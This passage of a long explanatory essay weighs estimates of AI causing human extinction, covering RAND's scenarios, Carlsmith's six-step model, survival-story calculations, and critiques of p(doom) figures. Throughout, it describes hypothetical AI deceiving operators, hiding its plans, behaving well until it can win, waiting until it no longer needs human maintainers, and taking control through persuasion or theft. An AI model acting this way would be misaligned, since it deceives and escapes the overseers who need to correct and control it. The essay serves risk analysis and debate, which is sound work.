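An attacker would therefore have to go after the survivors separately. The researchers could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move to the poles if necessary. However, industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and some of them stay in the air for centuries. In Scientific American, Vermeer writes that releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the mass of plastic people make each year would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Of the methods considered, this one could most clearly kill everyone, and the report calls it "a true extinction threat". But AI's role in it is also the least obvious, and the report says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

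Such a scheme would also take a long time, and someone might notice. If inspectors had a 20% chance of discovering it each year, it would have about an 11% chance of staying secret for ten years. Monitoring has worked in practice, though slowly. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas that governments had banned to protect the ozone layer, had been rising for about five years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

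The report's conclusions about each method don't show what would happen if someone combined the methods. The report acknowledges that a disease would not have to be as lethal to cause extinction if a second attack killed the survivors. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the attack.

### Four capabilities

In all three scenarios, an AI system would need four things. It would need extinction as an objective, since the authors think that none of these disasters could kill everyone by accident. It would need control of the physical systems that do the damage, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people to get their help and to hide what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep working after the people who maintained it had died, because society would collapse long before the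 last survivors were gone.

Vermeer says that the attempt would fail if even one of the four were missing. The chance of extinction by these routes therefore can't be higher than the chance of the least likely item on the list. How much lower it is depends on whether the four tend to arrive together. Suppose each has a 20% chance of existing in some system by 2100. If they are independent, the chance that one system has them all is

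0.2⁴ = 0.16%

If a single advance in general ability would bring all four, the chance is 20%, or 125 times as high. Neither extreme is realistic, because persuasion and planning probably improve together, but a workforce of robots that can run power stations needs factories as well as intelligence. Greater capability also doesn't automatically give a system the objective of killing people.

An AI could have intent in the report's sense without valuing extinction for its own sake, though. Because of instrumental convergence, it might plan to kill people as a step towards a different goal.

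Observers can also watch for signs that AI is getting closer to meeting these requirements. Vermeer writes that developers are already building more autonomous systems and have seen that AI can scheme and deceive. A system that can deceive still needs people to maintain it, and how long that lasts will depend largely on robotics. In a separate paper, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots will be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It expects robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and thinks existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people apply them properly. Still, more robots that can repair machinery and run a power grid would weaken one of the best reasons to think extinction would be difficult.

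### Methods nobody examined

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on threats to human survival, published a reply a month after RAND's report came out. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Observatory complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. In the Observatory's view, RAND's researchers were trying to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves.

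The complaint matters most for the systems people worry about most. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains, scenarios in which AI escapes control typically assume a machine that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Such a machine might invent a method that nobody has listed. Similarly, Rutherford's doubts about atomic power were sound for the methods he knew.

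A reader who commented on the Observatory's post thought this objection was too easy. He argued that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, so the critics should name a strategy that RAND had missed. The request is fair, because an appeal to unknown methods would count equally against any reassuring study, however thorough. But failing to name a strategy proves little, just as a spectator could bet on Deep Blue without knowing its next move. The analogy is limited, though, because the spectator could judge Deep Blue by its past games, and there is no such record for superintelligent machines.

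How far an unsuccessful search should lower an estimate depends on what the search covered and how likely it was to succeed. A reader might give a 10% chance that an easy method exists among the three kinds RAND studied, and an 80% chance that the team would have found it if it did. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers her estimate from 10% to about 2%. If she also gives a 10% chance to an easy method of some other kind, that estimate stays at 10%, because the team did not look there.

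### Why some estimates are so low

Sceptical forecasters can add reasons that RAND's scenarios only touch on, such as the way societies respond to early disasters. Weaker AI systems will come before stronger ones, and if some of them attempt harm and fail, people will have a chance to tighten controls. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect this response before the death toll reaches a tenth of humanity. The argument works less well against a system that can tell when it would fail and waits. The only warnings would then come from less capable systems, and governments might conclude that the danger came from those systems' clumsiness.

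AI also depends on infrastructure that people run. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and according to the RAND report, the infrastructure AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down" after enough deaths. An AI with goals to finish would therefore have good reason not to kill its maintainers today. This is a strong reason to expect no extinction by 2030, but a much weaker one for 2100, because the dependence might end and an AI that understood its position could wait until it did.

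Public sceptics are most confident about roughly this range of dates. After Coxon told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humans might not be here in five years, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called such talk an absurd fantasy. But Marcus (2026) also writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI is already doing harm and poses many real risks. He defends Coxon against personal attacks and considers some of Coxon's claims true and others speculative.

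The superforecasters gave extinction low odds mainly because they doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe at all, and less because killing everyone would be hard. Their median was 2% for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity and 0.38%, about a fifth of that, for extinction. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what any one forecaster believes, but a reader who accepts RAND's account of the obstacles might expect far fewer than one such catastrophe in five to end in extinction. The superforecasters may have assumed that an AI able and willing to kill a billion people would often be able to kill everyone.

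Lesser disasters can matter more than extinction even to someone who takes the risk seriously. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a standard formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the chance of the dangerous event, the exposure is what people stand to lose, and the vulnerability is how much of it the event would destroy. RAND argues that humanity's vulnerability to complete destruction is low. Suppose an AI-assisted attack has a 10% chance of happening and would kill a fifth of all people on average, but would kill everyone only one time in a thousand. The expected deaths among people alive today are then 166 million, of which extinction accounts for 830,000, or 0.5%.

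Benthall finds the phrase "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" grimly funny and asks what could be similarly bad. The usual answer is a permanent loss of human control, which RAND's team did not study.

### Control without extinction

Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which it says killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands then surrendered, though the bombing had killed only about 0.01% of its 9 million inhabitants. RAND, by contrast, asked what it would take to kill everyone.

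The example makes control look easier than it would be. It leaves out the soldiers who died in the days of fighting before the bombing, and the Germans already had an army in the country. They also lost control five years later, when Allied forces arrived from outside, so the occupation would not count as a lasting takeover. But if a machine ruled the whole world, there would be no outside army to end its rule. These objections don't undermine the Observatory's main point that people usually give in when resistance seems hopeless, long before they are all dead.

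A machine might not need much force. The Observatory suggests that it could use social and traditional media to shape what people believe, or steal money from banks and hire people to do its work. The Observatory grants that this is speculative and that "number crunching" could neither prove nor disprove it.

Two of RAND's four capabilities are unnecessary for a takeover. A machine could take control without aiming for extinction, and it wouldn't need to survive without human maintainers, because it could leave them alive and working. If each capability independently has a 20% chance, as assumed earlier, the chance of a machine having all four is 0.16%, and the chance of it having the two still needed is 4%. The 4% isn't an estimate of the chance of takeover, because the machine would also have to hold on to power against people who were still alive and might organise, go on strike or build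 rival systems.

Once a machine had lasting control, the obstacles to extinction would matter much less. It could use any means and take as long as it liked. In the example of the 500 hidden communities, a second search as thorough as the first would cut each one's chance of escaping both to 0.01%, if the two searches were independent. The chance that none escaped would then be

0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

One repetition raises the figure from under 1% to 95%. RAND's obstacles are therefore formidable for a machine that has to succeed before people can stop it, but they offer little protection once people no longer can. People's survival would then depend mainly on the machine's goals. It might kill them to free up land and energy, or let them live because they were useful or didn't get in its way.

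AI could also take control without an attack. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks people could lose all power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually, and that this could be more likely than not. RAND's findings hardly apply to the gradual version, because it doesn't require anyone to hide a weapon.

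The two sides also disagree about what to do. In Scientific American, Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people greatly value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. The first three would help against an attack by a machine, a government or a terrorist, but would do little against an AI system that gained power by persuading and paying people. The Observatory calls it irresponsible to wait and see. It notes that the full report treats two of its nuclear scenarios as serious risks even though they fall short of extinction. In one, AI deceives the people who can order a launch, and in the other it gains unauthorised control of the weapons.

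The difficulty of extinction has not led RAND to ignore loss of control, which another of its teams addressed in the same year. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urge governments and developers to build strong safety cultures and make systems secure from the design stage onwards.

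## The case that the risk is one in ten or more

RAND's researchers asked whether an AI could kill everyone but gave no probability. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC programme Newsnight that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes his caveat that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

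His 10% matches the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, but it is a much more alarming forecast, because the survey's question had no deadline and did not require anyone to die. If the risk stayed at 10% in each of the next seven decades, the chance of extinction by the end of them would be

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

Hinton did not say that the risk would stay constant. After getting through the first decade with very capable machines, people might have learned to control them, which would lower the risk, or might face more capable ones, which would raise it.

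### What the high figures refer to

At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. He publicly backed his departing colleague Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger considers the extinction risk from today's chatbots low, but he fears that an intelligence explosion could produce a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. He says Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning one.

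Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, puts the risk at about half.

Axios also lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", which might leave many survivors, so he may well think extinction is less likely than Hinton does.

Yudkowsky and Soares give no percentage. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an undated forecast that everyone will die if a company builds superhuman AI with present methods. A reader who fully accepts this forecast, but sees a 30% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building such a system, should put the risk at 70%.

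### Carlsmith's six steps

A figure such as Hinton's comes without the assumptions behind it, but Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out his one by one. In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he compares AI development to building "something akin to a second advanced species". People who make this comparison often point out that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, apparently because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the argument suggestive but far from airtight. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the machines they build.

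The full report, Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, therefore breaks the worry into six claims about the period up to 2070. The claims concern what he calls APS systems. These systems are *advanced*, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out *plans* in pursuit of objectives. They are also *strategically aware*, meaning their plans take account of what power over people would make possible.

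The table gives Carlsmith's original probabilities beside the higher ones from *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* by the forecaster Eli Lifland. Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier claims being true.

| Claim, by 2070 | Original value | Lifland's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
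| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
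| All six | 5% | 30% |

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six values:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

The first value is his own forecast of AI progress. He set the second no higher than 80% because collections of narrow programs might do the work that seems to need a planner. That doubt looks weaker now that companies sell AI agents, but raising the second value to 99% would lift the total only to 6.4%.

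The third value matters more. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to avoid seeking power in the circumstances it actually meets, and its operators can limit both those circumstances and its abilities. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many problems before deployment, unless a system deceives its testers.

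On the fourth step, he thinks smaller accidents would give companies and governments a chance to react first. He gives the fifth step only 40% because he sees a large gap between a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and the loss of all human power. He puts the sixth below 100% because a future run by machines might turn out well, though he thinks losing power unintentionally would very likely be a catastrophe.

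### How far two inputs move the answer

Suppose a reader accepts four of Carlsmith's values but thinks he is too optimistic about alignment and about society's ability to recover. She raises the third and fifth values from 40% to 60%, and gets

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.65 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 11.6%

Her brother is more hopeful on the same two points and lowers both to 20%, which gives 1.3%. Their answers differ by a factor of nine, although neither gave an extreme estimate for any step. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He adds that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

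Lifland's estimate of 30% is towards the top of the range from 1% to 40%. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe of any kind, including those outside the six steps, at 35–40%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no reason and no new values for the steps. According to the brother and sister's arithmetic, moderate increases in two of the steps would be enough. One possible influence is a change he describes in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He writes that he has come to give less weight to his gut, which had always been more sceptical than his reasoning.

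When he first heard about the risk in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. Later he asked someone at an Oxford research institute how to picture an AI killing people, and the person answered "whirling knives". For years the danger felt unreal to him, and he took that as a sign the argument might be wrong. He now thinks having only a vague picture of the danger is weak evidence against the argument. Young men who left for the First World War might have agreed that trenches would be unpleasant, but they had no feeling for what that meant until they arrived.

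The same essay argues that a person whose credence is 5% should never think it more than 50% likely that her credence will one day reach 10%. If she did, more than half of her possible futures would contain a well-founded credence of at least 10%, so her credence today should already be above 5%. Carlsmith's estimate doubled in about a year, which doesn't by itself show that he made a mistake. But someone who expects each new model to raise her estimate should raise it now.

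### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), list four things that could save humanity and treat the risk as the chance that all four fail. In a *technical plateau*, the science proves too hard for anyone to build an extremely powerful AI. In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans the research. Under *alignment*, extremely powerful AIs exist but have no goal that destroying humanity would serve. Under *oversight*, some do have such a goal, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

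One of their calculations follows a person they call an "alignment fan". Each of her values assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed.

| Safeguard | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 20% | 80% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% |
| Oversight | 40% | 60% |

The chance that humanity is destroyed is then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%

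Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of working puts the risk at 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each a 10% chance puts it at about 66%, and an optimist who gives each a 90% chance puts it at one in 10,000. The pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues apply that ratio to survival, but the two estimates of survival, about 34% and 99.99%, differ by less than a factor of three.

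The paper argues that nobody is entitled to be 90% confident in each of the four things that could prevent a takeover: a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight. Money and talent are pouring into AI, which counts against a technical plateau. A ban needs rival countries to agree while each hopes to profit from AI. It probably also needs a frightening accident first, but the accidents that are likely to happen are too small to persuade anyone. Alignment has to overcome competition for energy and other resources, and oversight has to work almost perfectly for a very long time. Even someone who sees an 80% chance that AI either plateaus or is banned must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed if neither happens, or else their estimate of the risk can't be under 5%.

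These results are not rivals to Carlsmith's 5%, because the paper looks thousands of years ahead. Suppose the chance of destruction were a steady one in 1,000 per year. It would come to about 4% between now and 2070, and to

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

over three thousand years. The event is different too. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a future in which machines hold political power and leave people a good deal of freedom, which could meet Carlsmith's fifth condition and would be a takeover.

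The method overstates the risk if the list of safeguards is incomplete. If the alignment fan added a fifth entry for everything she hadn't thought of, and gave it a 30% chance of working, her risk estimate would fall from 21.6% to 15.1%. The authors accept that other survival stories could be added, though they doubt that these would be enough to support the strong optimist. They also stretch the existing four to cover unusual cases. They count hostile machines holding one another in check as a kind of oversight, and people fleeing to planets that the machines don't want as a kind of alignment. This changes what the numbers mean, so a reader who gave alignment 50% while picturing only well-behaved machines should raise her figure to include escape to other planets.

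The paper also does not account separately for the obstacles to extinction that RAND describes. It defines an AI as "extremely powerful" only if it has the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so a reader who finds those obstacles convincing has to account for them by raising the chance of a technical plateau.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Both methods multiply a string of moderate numbers, which can give a badly wrong result. In the best-known example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's numbers for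 the two remaining stages would have implied at most 25%.

A 2% forecast is not wrong merely because the event happens. But Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that Silver likely made a mistake in the later stages. The 50% for stage five should have been Trump's chance of passing it given that he had already passed the first four, and by then he would have been a much stronger candidate than he appeared to Silver in August.

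The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and a forecaster gives each of them 50% because she has no idea whether alignment is hard. If it is hard, she thinks each step has a 90% chance. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Multiplying 50% three times gives 12.5%, but her own beliefs imply

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

If the first step went wrong, that would be strong evidence that alignment is hard, so she should have put the second step at 82% and the third at 89%. A second source of error is that few people are comfortable giving a figure like 89% for an event decades away. Anyone who keeps every step near the middle of the scale can make any conclusion look improbable by adding steps. The third error is to leave out routes that skip a step. For example, a laboratory might deploy a dangerous system that did not even look attractive, and Carlsmith's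 chain leaves out that route.

Carlsmith lists all three problems himself. He calls his total a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for the missing routes. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three steps and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. He admits this check is weak, because he was used to the six steps and chose the new values to agree with the old ones.

Lifland suspects a subtler bias, in which a chain of steps ending in disaster leads readers to picture one machine and ask whether it would succeed. Humanity is safe only once no company or government will deploy such a machine, which is harder to achieve than the failure of a single machine. He would rather estimate how likely people are to reach a stable, safe situation. Carlsmith replied that the point about many actors was important, but that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many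 other issues, such as people misusing machines that work as intended.

Yudkowsky goes too far in calling the whole method "doomed", since some events do need several things to happen. Carlsmith answers that refusing to split a claim can hide how much it assumes. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, says that a careful breakdown may give a low number because the method is biased or because the risk truly depends on several steps. He would give some weight to each explanation, but leans towards the second.

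The opposite error exists as well. Suppose someone lists ten separate ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each a modest 10%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns against estimating a risk by listing the routes to it and combining their probabilities. Ten per cent sounds cautious for a single route, but adding more routes pushes the total towards certainty, just as adding more required steps to an argument pushes its probability towards zero.

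Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and considers it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3%. He argues that averages are misleading here because people are unsure of each input by a factor of ten or more. The three-step example illustrates this if each step's chance is still either 10% or 90%, but independently of the other steps, so that there are eight equally likely combinations. The risk is 72.9% in one combination and 8.1% or less in the other seven, including four where it is below 1%. The average is 12.5%.

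So it can be true both that the risk is probably low and that a reasonable person's credence in disaster is one in eight. She needs this average to decide how much to spend on precautions, because the single bad combination contributes nearly three-quarters of it. Bates's presentation of the result is more useful to a researcher who hopes to find out which combination is real. The result also depends on the questions being unrelated. If one hidden fact, such as the difficulty of alignment, settles all three, the average rises to the 36.5% of the earlier example.

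In the discussion under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that a 5% risk meant 95% confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070. That seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". But it is usually modest to be 95% confident that a detailed story about the next fifty years won't come true, and Carlsmith says that his own story feels like "a very specific way things could go". Bensinger's objection is persuasive only to someone who thinks that building such machines would normally end in disaster and that survival would need a special explanation.

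### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

Carlsmith's original probabilities imply that if the first two claims come true, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 is about 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of catastrophe close to 100% once superhuman AI exists. Agreeing with them requires treating the third, fourth and fifth claims as almost certain.

Their case starts with how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals directly, and nobody can yet read from the numbers what the system is aiming at. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, so a high score doesn't show which of them the system has. Similarly, natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but people later invented sweeteners that supply none, which nobody could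 have predicted by watching their ancestors eat fruit.

A machine far more capable than people would also find ways of satisfying its goals that never came up in training. Few of those ways would require people to be alive, and by instrumental convergence most would work better if the machine were in control. A machine that understood its position would behave well until it could win, so engineers would get the first real test of their methods on a machine they could no longer stop. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list the need to succeed on the "first critical try" among six reasons why alignment is hard. They add that only one of the many ways to specify a machine's goals is right. They also expect competition to make firms hand over decisions to AI whether or not anyone has solved alignment, because a firm that waits for human approval will lose to one that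 doesn't.

Each part of this argument is plausible, but that isn't enough to make its conclusion nearly certain. If the argument makes four independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is about 66%. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that if survival needs four independent things to go right, each with a 50% chance, humanity has only about a 6% chance of surviving.

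Which calculation fits depends mostly on whether people can correct their mistakes. The danger from an AI with slightly wrong goals grows with what it can get away with, and Carlsmith gives considerable weight to limits on that. If systems gain power gradually, engineers will see many failures that do limited damage, and the first system able to take over will differ only a little from others they have already tested, so the "first critical try" will not be much of a leap. If abilities jump far ahead within months, lessons from the weaker systems may not carry over, and Yudkowsky and Soares have a much stronger case. Even then, their conclusion requires the AI's goals to leave no room for people, and the sweetener example doesn't establish that, because people who use sweeteners still eat.

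### A theory without an early test

Critics complain that the theory makes no prediction anyone could check before a takeover. Until then, its defenders can say that the machines are not yet capable enough or are waiting for an opportunity.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, much as Yudkowsky argued about Deep Blue, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to predict where each of its molecules will be after five minutes.

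The reply doesn't show that their own forecast is reasonable. People are sure the ice will melt because they have seen ice melt countless times and have a tested theory of heat, but they have no comparable record or theory for superhuman machines.

The argument does imply some things people can observe earlier, such as systems that deceive their operators or resist being switched off, but less pessimistic people expect some of that too. Suppose Yudkowsky and Soares would have put the chance of seeing such behaviour by now at 95%, and someone who thinks the problems are fixable would have put it at 80%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, which raises a credence of 10% to just under 12%.

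Good behaviour by AI systems is also only weak evidence against the takeover theory. Suppose a decade without serious trouble from highly capable systems is certain if the theory is false and 80% likely if it is true, because the machines would be waiting for a chance to act. Someone who was 99% confident in the theory before such a decade should still be 98.8% confident after it.

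## The case against putting a number on it

When Geoffrey Hinton put the risk at 10%, he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the published probabilities of an AI catastrophe are guesses, and that stating a guess as a percentage makes it look like the result of a method. They reissued the essay in autumn 2026 with "(still)" added to the title.

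Narayanan and Kapoor object to these figures only as a basis for public policy. They accept such forecasts from researchers and companies, and Narayanan advises the LEAP expert panel. But a government has to justify its decisions to the people who lose by them. If it banned the open release of AI models, which lets anyone download and adapt them, many people and companies would lose something they value. An expert's estimate of a 10% risk would not adequately justify that loss. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would take it seriously without asking for their evidence.

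### Three ways to persuade a sceptic

In their view, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers use induction to estimate the chance that a driver will crash, based on how often crashes occurred in a *reference class*, a set of past cases such as drivers in the same city. Another insurer might choose a different class and get an estimate 20% higher, which is close enough for the business. The choice is harder for rarer events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that they could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths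 as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

Deduction needs a trustworthy model of how the event comes about. Sherlock Holmes can give exact odds of catching a thief because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a jewel hidden in one of them. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and assume that a machine of equal ability would need about as much. Even if that assumption were right, it would have no bearing on whether people could control the machine. Carlsmith's six-step calculation has the form of a deduction, but he supplied each probability by judgement.

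The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind, and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One suggestion was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. After months of argument, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48.

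Such a spread proves that many of the experts are badly wrong, but not that all of them are. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, thinks the predictions vary so widely "because we are clueless". But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the forecasters who gave higher figures, and she would have no basis for that judgment if we were completely clueless.

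*We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, makes a more workable version of the complaint by separating *risk*, where past cases show how often each outcome occurs, from *uncertainty*, where there are no cases to count. A percentage for AI catastrophe expresses a person's confidence and is far less well founded than lottery odds. People can still use such percentages as long as everyone remembers this.

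### Why asteroids are different

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid wrecking civilisation, though no astronomer has seen that happen either. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from these to larger ones. Suppose impacts of a certain energy happen once a century, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them ten times rarer. An impact 10,000 times as energetic would then have about a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any given century. To work out how large an impact would be catastrophic, scientists can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin harvests worldwide.

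The method works because a large rock obeys the same laws as a small one, and neither responds to what people do. A reader who commented on the essay added that an astronomer can leave out human action and still get a well-defined figure, the risk if nobody tries to deflect anything. But without human action there would be no AI, so a p(doom) always includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent the disaster. A forecaster who expects an enormous effort may give a low figure, and a minister who reads it may decide that the effort is unnecessary.

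Forecasters can partly fix this by stating their assumptions. An estimate of "5% if governments do nothing, 1% if they require outside inspections" is more useful to the minister than "2%", though the 5% and 1% are still judgements.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

People who can't explain their reasoning can still earn trust by being right, as a good weather forecaster does. To compare records, researchers use scoring rules. The *Brier score* is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose Anna puts the chance of some disaster this year at 0.1%, Ben puts it at 1%, and the disaster does not occur. Their scores are

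Anna: 0.001² = 0.000001

Ben: 0.01² = 0.0001

Ben thought the disaster ten times as likely as Anna did, which made his score worse by about 0.0001. Both also forecast an election. Anna gives the eventual winner a 60% chance and Ben gives him 70%, so they score 0.16 and 0.09. Ben's score on the election is better by 0.07, roughly 700 times the difference on the disaster. He finishes with the better record, even if Anna's figure for the disaster was exactly right.

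Another common rule, the *logarithmic score*, takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, the election counts about 17 times as much as the disaster that never came. But a forecaster who gave zero probability to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. This penalty is a practical counterpart to Cromwell's rule.

In an extreme example, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and about a trillion under the Brier score.

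Those totals depend on the set-up. The two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and luck on the others outweighs the effect of that difference. Suppose Anna and Ben instead answered the same 1,000 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 0.1%. Ben, who gives each event a 1% chance, would expect about ten to happen, but on average only one would. If he were right, the chance of seeing one event or none would be only about one in 2,000, so his mistake would be plain. Insurers and airlines can detect overestimated risks this way because they have many comparable cases. Nobody has 1,000 independent questions that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds for forecasts of extinction.

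They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. These biases are plausible, but the essay leaves aside biases in the other direction, on the grounds that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom carries the burden of proof. That rule, like Huw Price's opposite one, doesn't help us estimate the size of the risk.

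They also have a weaker suspicion, that a forecaster who is unsure of the true figure has reason to report something near the top of her range because scoring rules penalize underestimates more heavily. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be one in a million or one in a hundred. The average is about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one. But 0.5% is the probability her beliefs imply, and she would need it to make a decision even if nobody scored her forecast.

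### Can anyone prove 10% wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the form of the claim. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be false.

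Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade does poorly on this test. If people are still alive in 2036, he can say that he always thought survival more likely. Survival has a 90% chance under an estimate of exactly 10% and a 99.9% chance under an estimate of 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. A reader who began the decade thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right would end it putting 47% on the first and 53% on the second.

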